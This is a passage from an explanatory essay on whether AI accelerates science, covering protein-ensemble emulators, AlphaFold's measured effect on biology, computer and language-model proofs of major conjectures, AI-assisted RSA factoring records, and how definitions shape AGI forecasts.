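A single predicted shape also leaves out motion. The enzyme adenylate kinase, for example, closes around the molecules it acts on and reopens to release the products. Newer networks therefore generate many shapes for one protein, ideally each as often as it occurs in nature. Experiments rarely measure these frequencies directly, so developers often train the networks on molecular dynamics. Jing, Berger and Jaakkola (2025), in *AI-based Methods for Simulating, Sampling, and Predicting Protein Ensembles*, list the simulations behind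 many of these models, including:

| Model | Simulated motion used in training | Other main training data |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFlow | 380 microseconds | Experimental structures |
| EquiJump | 8.2 milliseconds, from the 12 proteins folded on Anton | None listed |
| BioEmu (Microsoft) | 200 milliseconds | AlphaFold predictions and measurements of protein stability |

AlphaFlow's simulations came from a public collection called ATLAS. *Aligning Protein Conformation Ensemble Generation with Physical Feedback* (2025) describes the collection, which has three runs of 100 nanoseconds for each of 1,390 proteins. Runs that short miss most of the slower changes biologists care about. BioEmu's training set contained about 25 times as much simulated time as the whole 2011 Anton study.

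These models are largely learned emulators, and they save a lot of time. *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that BioEmu can generate 1,000 shapes of a 300-amino-acid protein in less than an hour. Jing and colleagues note that simulating even microseconds takes several days on a GPU.

Zha and colleagues found that BioEmu's pattern of flexible and rigid regions agreed well with simulations for 39 of 50 proteins. They also tested ten proteins that change shape when another molecule attaches. BioEmu produced both shapes for nine, but it favoured the shape the protein takes with the molecule attached, even though no other molecule was present. It also couldn't distinguish mutations that drive cancer from ones that merely accompany it.

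In November, *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026) described Microsoft's newer model, which can also predict motion over time. Given a structure and a time gap, the model generates a plausible later structure without calculating the steps in between. In one test, it ran 500 simulations of a loose protein fragment near its partner, each covering 6.5 milliseconds. The fragment attached correctly in 78 per cent of them. The 500 simulations covered more than three seconds in total, which would take over 3 × 10^15 steps of molecular dynamics.

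BioEmu2's accuracy is less impressive than its speed. For proteins and protein complexes, it found only about half of the states that molecular dynamics visits. For the states it did find, its energy errors were around 1 kilocalorie per mole, so it typically made a state about five times too common or too rare. Gastegger and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how accurately it predicts the rates of slow binding and folding. Even a perfect emulator would reproduce any errors in the force field it learned from.

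### Did research become faster?

The number of available protein structures has grown greatly since AlphaFold 2. Fortune (2025) reports that scientists had determined the structures of about 180,000 proteins before AlphaFold 2, and that predictions now exist for more than 240 million. Google DeepMind (2025) describes shorter research timelines at some laboratories and says more than 35,000 papers have cited AlphaFold. But the numbers of predictions and citations don't measure how much more biologists discover.

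Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists who had similar earlier careers. The adopters submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures but published only 2.5 per cent more papers. At the laboratory level, the difference in papers was 5.1 per cent and only marginally significant. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods and report.

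These figures don't prove that AlphaFold 2 caused the difference. Laboratories with more money or ambition may have adopted it sooner, and the study identified adopters by their citations, but citing the tool doesn't always mean using it.

Hill and Stein instead counted the output of the whole field. After removing near-duplicates and Covid proteins, they examined 61,638 experimental protein structures that researchers deposited from 2017 to early 2024. The rate of deposits barely changed after July 2021, when DeepMind released the program and its first large set of predictions.

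The two results can be reconciled. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) report that 20.5 per cent of the structures deposited in 2024 were linked to papers citing AlphaFold 2. If AlphaFold 2 led the scientists behind these structures to produce 47 per cent more, they would have contributed about 14 structures without it for every 20.5 they deposited. The field's total would then have risen by only about 7 per cent, which could be hard to see in a count that varies from quarter to quarter.

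AlphaFold 2 has changed how laboratories work. In X-ray crystallography, the most common experimental method, researchers grow crystals of a protein, record the pattern that X-rays make when they hit them, and work out the structure from that pattern. This last step is easiest with a similar structure as a starting point. Before AlphaFold 2, researchers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a similar known structure than for other proteins. By early 2024, the difference was less than ten points. For more than half of the unfamiliar structures solved with the shortcut by then, researchers reported starting from an AlphaFold prediction, though they still had to grow the crystals.

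### A change in what biologists study

Hill and Stein also examined research that uses structures. They followed 546,646 proteins and compared those that already had an experimental structure with those that did not, for which AlphaFold 2 provided a lot of new information. Papers on the proteins without an experimental structure increased by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 per cent by 2024.

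This comparison is stronger evidence of cause than comparing adopters with non-adopters, because its two groups had followed similar trends before 2021. But it doesn't measure how much total research increased. If papers on solved proteins fell by 10 per cent and papers on unsolved ones rose by 10 per cent, the relative increase would be 22 per cent, even if the total stayed the same.

Sun and colleagues also found that the share of experimental projects on novel proteins, which had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, stopped falling after AlphaFold 2's release. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in papers citing AlphaFold and in proteins for which it made high-confidence predictions, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

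Hill and Stein give an example of what a prediction can contribute. The biochemist Andrea Pauli's team knew that a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for a sperm protein, Tmem81, led them to suspect that it joined two others to form a complex that recognises Bouncer. The team had to test this in the laboratory before publishing it in 2024.

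### The rest of the way to a drug

A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop. Researchers first establish that a protein matters in a disease, then look for a molecule that binds to it and improve that molecule. They then test the molecule for toxicity, mostly in animals, before running clinical trials. Knowing the protein's structure helps most with finding and improving the molecule. Scientists published the structure of an essential HIV protein in 1989, but the first drug that blocked it, saquinavir, reached patients only in 1995, even though regulators had sped up their reviews because of the AIDS epidemic.

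Hill and Stein looked for an early effect on drug development by counting published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins. They found no increase up to 2024 in tests on proteins whose structures were previously unsolved. This is weak evidence, because the estimate is imprecise and companies leave many of their tests unpublished. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists still know too little about what these proteins do in disease. The number of papers on that question has increased, so drug research on these proteins may follow.

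It is fair to say that AlphaFold 2 transformed protein structure prediction. Although it is not a mind-like system, it made accurate predictions routine for proteins far larger than those Anton had folded. The evidence that it greatly sped up biology as a whole is much weaker, since experimental output rose little and the clearest change was in which proteins people studied. New drugs could still strengthen that evidence, because the predictions have been available for only about five years. But even if the predictions help chemists find better molecules, researchers will still have to test those molecules in animals and people.

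## Mathematical proof by exhaustive search and by language models

Mathematicians need a proof to establish a result, and anyone who can follow the steps can check it. They don't have to test the result on animals or people, as drug developers do. Since the 1970s, computers have helped with proofs by checking long lists of cases that people prepared. In 2026, language models settled several famous conjectures, in some cases with no human help beyond posing the question.

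### Turning an infinite question into a list of cases

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. There are infinitely many possible maps, so a computer can't try them all. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois reduced the problem to a finite one. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these.

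If this map contained a country with only three neighbours, shrinking that country to nothing would leave a smaller map, for which four colours are enough. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving one for the missing country, so the original map would need only four. The smallest five-colour map therefore can't contain such a country. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 more complicated arrangements of countries and showed, mostly by hand, that the map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to confirm that each arrangement is impossible for a similar reason.

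Critics objected that nobody could check so many cases by hand. In 2005, Georges Gonthier of Microsoft completed a version of the proof for a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, including the steps that people had checked on paper.

Appel and Haken needed programs written for their problem, but Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used general search programs in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. They asked whether it is possible to colour every whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5) is all one colour. They proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, so it can't exist for all whole numbers.

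Heule and his colleagues wrote the problem as a logical formula. For each number, a variable is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two conditions, called clauses:

x₃ or x₄ or x₅

(not x₃) or (not x₄) or (not x₅)

The first clause rules out three blues and the second rules out three reds. A program of 19 lines wrote out all 18,944 clauses for the numbers up to 7,825. If a number belongs to only one triple, the team could choose its colour last and so drop that triple. Repeating this step left 3,745 numbers to colour.

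### How a SAT solver searches

A SAT solver is a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying every clause in a formula. It picks a colour for one number and works out what follows. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 form a triple. When some number can be neither colour, the solver traces the contradiction back to the choices that caused it and adds a clause forbidding that combination. One such clause can rule out a vast number of colourings. The solver could never have tried all of the roughly 10^1,127 possible colourings of the 3,745 numbers one by one.

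Another program first split the problem into a million parts by fixing the colours of well-chosen numbers. The whole calculation took about two days on 800 processor cores. The team initially estimated 300,000 processor-hours, but cut this to 35,000 by manually adjusting the splitting rules for this problem.

The resulting proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues checked it with a separate program, and *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check with a program that was itself proved correct. That check took 2,608 processor-days. The check establishes the theorem only if the formula correctly represents the original question, and people had to verify that themselves.

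One part of the proof is easy to follow. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, while 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, which therefore can't be either colour. But the reason those four numbers must be coloured this way lies in the million cases. Heule and his colleagues write that, from a human point of view, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information".

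A SAT solver "learns" clauses during its search, but it doesn't learn from data. Like the minimax chess program, it follows rules that people wrote, so its status under the European definition is unclear. It can work on any problem that someone translates into clauses, but it can't do the translation itself. It is not a mind-like system.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can give many such pairs. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, each point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5: four along the grid lines and eight at the corners of 3-4-5 triangles. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes these distances 1. At distance 65, each such point has 36 others, and larger grids allow still more, so the number of pairs can grow slightly faster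 than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May 2026. Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that the model generated the mathematical argument in one attempt, and that people then improved the writing with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Erdős had used whole-number coordinates and let the grid grow. The model's proof instead uses a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems and keeps the size of the coordinates within a fixed limit. The resulting points lie in many dimensions, and the last step projects them onto a plane.

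Nine mathematicians checked the argument by reading it and gave a simplified version in the *Remarks*. There, ε is about 6 × 10^−38, so the extra factor n^ε reaches 2 only when the set has about 2^(1.6 × 10^37) points. No computer could list that many points, so nobody could have found this construction by testing sets of points.

The ideas were closer to existing mathematics than that number suggests. Much of the number theory was already in published papers. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, thinks mathematicians missed the construction because they mostly believed Erdős and tried to prove the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and failed. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found one if they had spent as long looking as they spent studying the model's proof, but without that proof nobody had a reason to bring them together.

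### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For some of these functions, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. This guarantees that nearby inputs never give the same output. The conjecture was that distant inputs never do either, so the output always determines the input.

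On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a function of three numbers for which this is false. With u = 1 + xy, its outputs are:

first output = u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

second output = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third output = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, the third output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other outputs take only a little longer to work out. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement credits the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the function and the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. They verified the example in the proof assistant Isabelle, and others verified it in Lean, another proof assistant.

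The mathematician Terence Tao explained the example a day later in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. For a function of this complexity, the determinant could contain about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel, but the three formulas have only 120 coefficients each to adjust. Tao concluded that the example was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". Even if a search tried only −1, 0 and 1 for each of the 360 coefficients, it would have about 10^172 functions to check, and it would miss this one, which has coefficients as large as 12.

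Mathematicians have since found a geometric reason why the example works. Each input is a pair of expressions, one linear and one quadratic, and the output is their product, a cubic. Three different inputs give the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because any of its three factors could be the linear one. But changing a pair slightly moves the roots only slightly, and it remains clear which root came from the linear factor, so nearby inputs give different outputs. Such pairs have five coefficients, and the remaining difficulty was to restrict the pairs to a set equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao has no fully satisfying geometric explanation of why this is possible. The conjecture remains open for functions of two numbers.

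### A faster method for 3-SAT

The Pythagorean formula is an example of 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying clauses that each contain three variables or their negations. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2^n steps. Earlier algorithms had reduced this to roughly 2^(0.39n). In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the number multiplying n can't fall below some fixed positive value. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it.

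AI models at two companies refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (roughly ten million words). Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper comes with a Lean proof and a label that lists human understanding of the work as "some parts".

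The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's version on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Its running time is roughly

2^(constant × n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction that multiplies n eventually shrinks towards zero, which refutes the hypothesis, but it does so extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, the fraction equals 1 for 65,536 variables, so the algorithm would be no faster than trying every combination. At 2^256 variables, or about 10^77, the fraction is still 0.5, worse than the older 0.39.

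The discovery therefore changes what mathematicians know about the limits of computing but does not make the Pythagorean search faster. Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the kind of solver that Heule's team used. The algorithm also gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

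OpenAI also provided a Lean proof, with a slightly weaker bound. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another. These proofs let people understand the result as well as trust it.

### Seventeen million lines for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on a single line. If true, it limits how irregularly the primes can be distributed. For example, a standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below one million, while the true number is 78,498, an error of 130. The hypothesis implies that when primes are counted below larger and larger numbers, this error grows at most slightly faster than the square root of the number. The square root of one million is 1,000.

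In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt the problem. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but improved a known lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November. By his own account, he steered the work towards adapting two ideas from a simpler setting, and Claude then supplied much of the advanced mathematics that he had not mastered. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) cites a journalist who contrasted these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

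*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. A very difficult calculation puts an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. A zero to the right of the critical line would make the sums exceed that limit. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left as well.

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Nobody had to read it all to check it. Lean's kernel, a relatively small program, tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier steps. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the announcement for judging such proofs:

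- Does the formal statement mean the same as the ordinary one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

People still have to answer the first question, which resembles the one about Heule's formula. It was easier to answer here because Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day.

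In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports the results of four checks he ran on university computers. Every file compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, Lean's kernel accepted all the files, and an independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems need. Several other people checked the proof separately.

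On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. Six kernels accepted it in a test that took five hours. The reduction suggests that the first version contained much repetition or unnecessary detail. Heule's team, by contrast, didn't know whether their theorem has any proof much shorter than a huge list of cases.

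Lean has verified the proof, but mathematicians do not yet fully understand it. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, but the draft of 22 November leaves thirteen steps unproved and relies on the Lean code for them.

### AI agents and the factoring records

In September 2026, language models contributed to a different kind of record. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding two large primes from their product alone. The number field sieve, the best public method for factoring the largest such products, is an elaborate version of a trick that also works on small numbers.

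The number 1,649 can be factored by combining remainders of squares. Dividing 41² by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². The product 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 1,649 must divide 114² − 80², which equals 34 × 194. The numbers 34 and 1,649 share the factor 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97. For a number with hundreds of digits, computers must collect enormous quantities of suitable remainders before combining them.

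The public factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September using its programming agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits, or 270 digits, on 19 September using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source factoring software to run on graphics chips, and the two men ran it on idle machines. Anyone can check the answers by multiplying the factors.

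The factoring was high-performance computing, done by a program that was neither a neural network nor mind-like. The language models did programming work that specialists could probably have done. Someone judging the danger from the factoring program alone would see an established method from number theory and miss how much less labour it took to speed it up with agents. The danger to encryption would be just as great if people had written the code. Weis said that organisations with many graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

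### Reasoning or search?

These results support the claim that general reasoning systems can find results that search alone cannot, if "search" means trying candidates one after another. Tao's remark about the Jacobian example and the size of the sets in the unit distance proof are good evidence for this. But the SAT solver didn't search that way either, and language models also make many attempts and discard most of them.

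In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that it said solved 372 major open problems. Fortnow points out in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems given to it, so it must have received more than 3,700. Daniel Litt, who co-wrote the *Remarks*, observes that the best autonomous results came from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood adds that a published success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof that was wrong.

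A single attempt also involves trial and error. The OpenAI model's written reasoning on the unit distance problem went quickly through a wide range of ideas before reaching the one that worked. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that organises this process explicitly. Many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the same problem without internet access, passing partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. After 15 rounds, they arrived at the central design of OpenAI's construction. However, the system's developers already knew that the conjecture was false, so they had chosen a problem on which such an effort could succeed.

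A mechanical checker makes repeated sampling much more powerful. If a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts and a program rejects the failures, 10,000 attempts will produce at least one proof about 63 per cent of the time. But a model needs a great deal of mathematical skill to succeed even that often. Typing symbols at random from an alphabet of 50 would produce a particular 1,000-symbol proof about once in 10^1,699 attempts, so sampling can compensate for unreliability but not for a lack of skill.

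The mathematician Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests a way to measure what search would have to do. Imagine the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct a proof. "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit, since the only alternative is to look for a proof. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because a program could try all 2^k possible hints. Twenty bits allow about a million possibilities, which is manageable, while 60 bits allow about 10^18. Gowers admits that the measure needs refinement, partly because some short hints are very surprising.

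By this measure, he suspects that the unit distance proof needed fairly few hints. He had been relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one "by trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky". Simpler proofs soon followed the 3-SAT algorithm, which suggests that it may have needed few hints too, though ideas often look obvious once someone has found them. The Riemann proof seems to need far more hints, but an expert supplied some of the most important ones. So the strongest evidence that models can produce long chains of original ideas comes from the case where the model had the most human help.

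Even so, people did less of the work than in the earlier computer proofs. Appel and Haken found the list of arrangements, and Heule's team wrote the clauses and adjusted the search. In the unit distance and 3-SAT results, the models chose which parts of mathematics to apply. Their breadth was useful because few specialists in the geometry of points know the necessary number theory, and a fast SAT solver could not have connected the two fields.

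### Why other sciences may be slower

An unsuccessful proof uses little more than computation and the time needed to check it. OpenAI could therefore accept failure on more than 90 per cent of its problems. A biologist who tests thousands of poor ideas uses up materials and laboratory time, and no equivalent of Lean can determine from a written argument whether a drug is safe.

Anthropic's work on proteins has this limit. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude took just under four weeks to make more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules run about four times faster on average. Faster software can't establish that a designed protein attaches to its target, so the announcement also offers laboratory tests for more than 5,000 designs.

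Mathematicians had also stated these conjectures precisely, in one case more than 160 years earlier, so a model could start working on the answer immediately. Biologists often don't have such a precise question, because they don't yet know what many proteins do in disease.

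## What counts as AI in forecasts of faster science

Many forecasters expect AI to speed up science, including fields that depend on slow experiments. Their dates range from 2027 to the next century, partly because they are predicting different events. Some definitions would count a large enough set of specialised tools like AlphaFold 2, while others require one system that can do almost anything a person can do at a desk.

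### Transformative AI, PASTA and AI services

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" roughly as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He set no condition on how the AI works or how many tasks it can do. A collection of narrow tools would therefore qualify if their combined effect were that large.

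A physics simulator is harder to classify. Suppose engineers used one to design a cheap fusion reactor, and cheap electricity then transformed the economy. The effect would be large enough to count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition, but that definition leaves "AI" undefined, so whether the simulator is transformative AI depends on which definition of AI one uses. The OECD's definition could include the simulator, while the EU's AI Act probably excludes a program that only solves equations people wrote.

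In 2021, Karnofsky proposed a more specific category on his blog, Cold Takes. PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or several working together, and he thought it might not need to be generally intelligent. Narrow tools would have difficulty meeting this standard because they do only part of the work. A laboratory with AlphaFold 2, a SAT solver and a learned weather model would still need people to choose problems, design experiments and make sense of odd results. A simulator could replace some experiments, but it could be only one component of PASTA.

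In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a bounded task. One might search the literature, another design a molecule and another train new AI models. Together they could match a single general machine, and because some of them develop new services, the collection could also improve itself. His description deliberately includes narrow tools, and a simulator could be one of the services. Developers now often give language models bounded tasks, as Drexler expected, but the same general model can do many of them.

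### Machines that can do every task

Surveys of experts usually ask what machines will be able to do. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Because the definition says "machines", a different machine could do each task, as long as no human helps. A simulator doesn't qualify, because it can't drive a lorry or write a contract.

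*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) records that an earlier survey, from 2019, defined human-level machine intelligence as machines being "collectively able" to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition explicitly lets narrow tools count together. It is also a lower standard, since the machines can fall short on nearly a tenth of the tasks.

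Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who defined intelligence with Hutter in 2007, uses "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. Separate tools don't qualify, because the definition requires one agent, and neither does a simulator. But if a program chose among hundreds of narrow tools and combined their results, someone could argue that the whole arrangement was an agent. Weitzel found the same gap in legal definitions, none of which specifies where a system ends.

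The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks the path to more capable AI into five milestones. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. Two of the milestones depend on which workers a company would prefer to keep:

| Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
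| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | The AI is further above the company's best researcher than that person is above the median one, by a factor of two |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
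| Artificial superintelligence | The AI is further above the best people than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

A set of coding tools could meet the first condition if it left no work for engineers. For SAR, the tools would also need what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. Separate tools could in principle meet even the last two conditions, but nearly every intellectual task would need its own tool. A physics simulator meets none of the five conditions.

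### How wording moves the dates

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They asked some about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, 69 years later, even though machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the two should happen at about the same time.

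Other surveys in the series found a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers roughly the first of them, reported a forecast that full automation was 122 years away, much later than HLMI. In 2022, the forecast dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but suggest several reasons. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have brought difficulties to mind. Some may have considered physical work only after seeing the word "occupations", or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

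Forecasts of HLMI also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents were given probabilities, including 50 per cent, and estimated when HLMI would become that likely. Their combined answer for 50 per cent was 17 years away. The other half were given numbers of years and estimated how likely HLMI was to exist by then. Their answers implied a 50 per cent chance in 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the answers from both halves.

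AI has already reached one of the survey's milestones far ahead of its median date. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, ten years longer than they gave it to install the wiring in a new house. The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem, and Alpöge released the Lean proof found with Claude in November 2026, three years after the survey. Alpöge guided the work, which might disqualify the proof on a strict reading of the question, but that alone hardly accounts for a gap of more than two decades. Experts still disagreed widely in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that one quarter of a panel gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving such a problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent.

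More recent surveys define their events differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A secret model inside a company therefore does not count, however capable. Experts also forecast whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could happen after AGI arrives.

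Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets Anthropic's term "powerful AI" before assessing the forecast. It takes the term to mean AI that can automate virtually all AI research and the scientific work that people can do remotely. This definition excludes physical laboratory work, which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
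|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | HLMI | Even chance by 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | Even chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Commercial AGI, by agreement of the panel | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, 2026 | AGI | Median best guess 2032 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65 per cent chance before 2028 |

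The table's 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are much earlier. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Different definitions can't explain why these forecasts are so much earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's median, because TED-AI has to match top experts, not just the 90th percentile. The two groups disagree about how fast AI is improving.

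Lifland's group also revised its forecasts quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates for an Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Three months later, Lifland expected a harder milestone more than two years before the date he had given for the Automated Coder. The main cause was a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Several methods of extrapolation gave dates for SAR between early 2027 and mid-2028, but most of them used that report or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

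### What happens when one step becomes free

Two simple models show why forecasters care whether faster science comes from better tools or from machines that do research. The first concerns bottlenecks. If a step takes up a share s of a project's time and a new tool makes it k times as fast, then

speed-up of the project = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose a ten-year project spends three years working out the shape of a protein. If a program makes that step instant, the project takes seven years and runs 10/7 = 1.43 times as fast. If the program makes the step only ten times as fast, the project still runs 1.37 times as fast, which is most of the gain possible from speeding up that step. If a second tool removed another three years, the project would take four years and run 2.5 times as fast as it did at first.

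The formula gives the same result whether a physics simulator, a neural network or a faster centrifuge saves the time. The speedup depends on how many steps a system can take over. A narrow tool quickly reaches the limit set by the steps it can't do. A system that could do every step, including the experiments, would have no such limit.

AI companies are limited by the parts of their own work that AI doesn't speed up. On the forum LessWrong, a discussion of a post by the researcher Thomas Kwa considers a company where coding takes half of everyone's time. If each piece of finished work needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, even instant coding could at most double the output. The company could test many more ideas but might find good ones only about as often as before.

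The model assumes the other steps stay the same length, which is sometimes wrong. A protein prediction can also shorten a later step by showing a biologist which experiments aren't worth doing.

### Better instruments and more researchers

The second model comes from economics. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb used a simple equation in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020):

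rate of progress = progress per researcher × number of researchers

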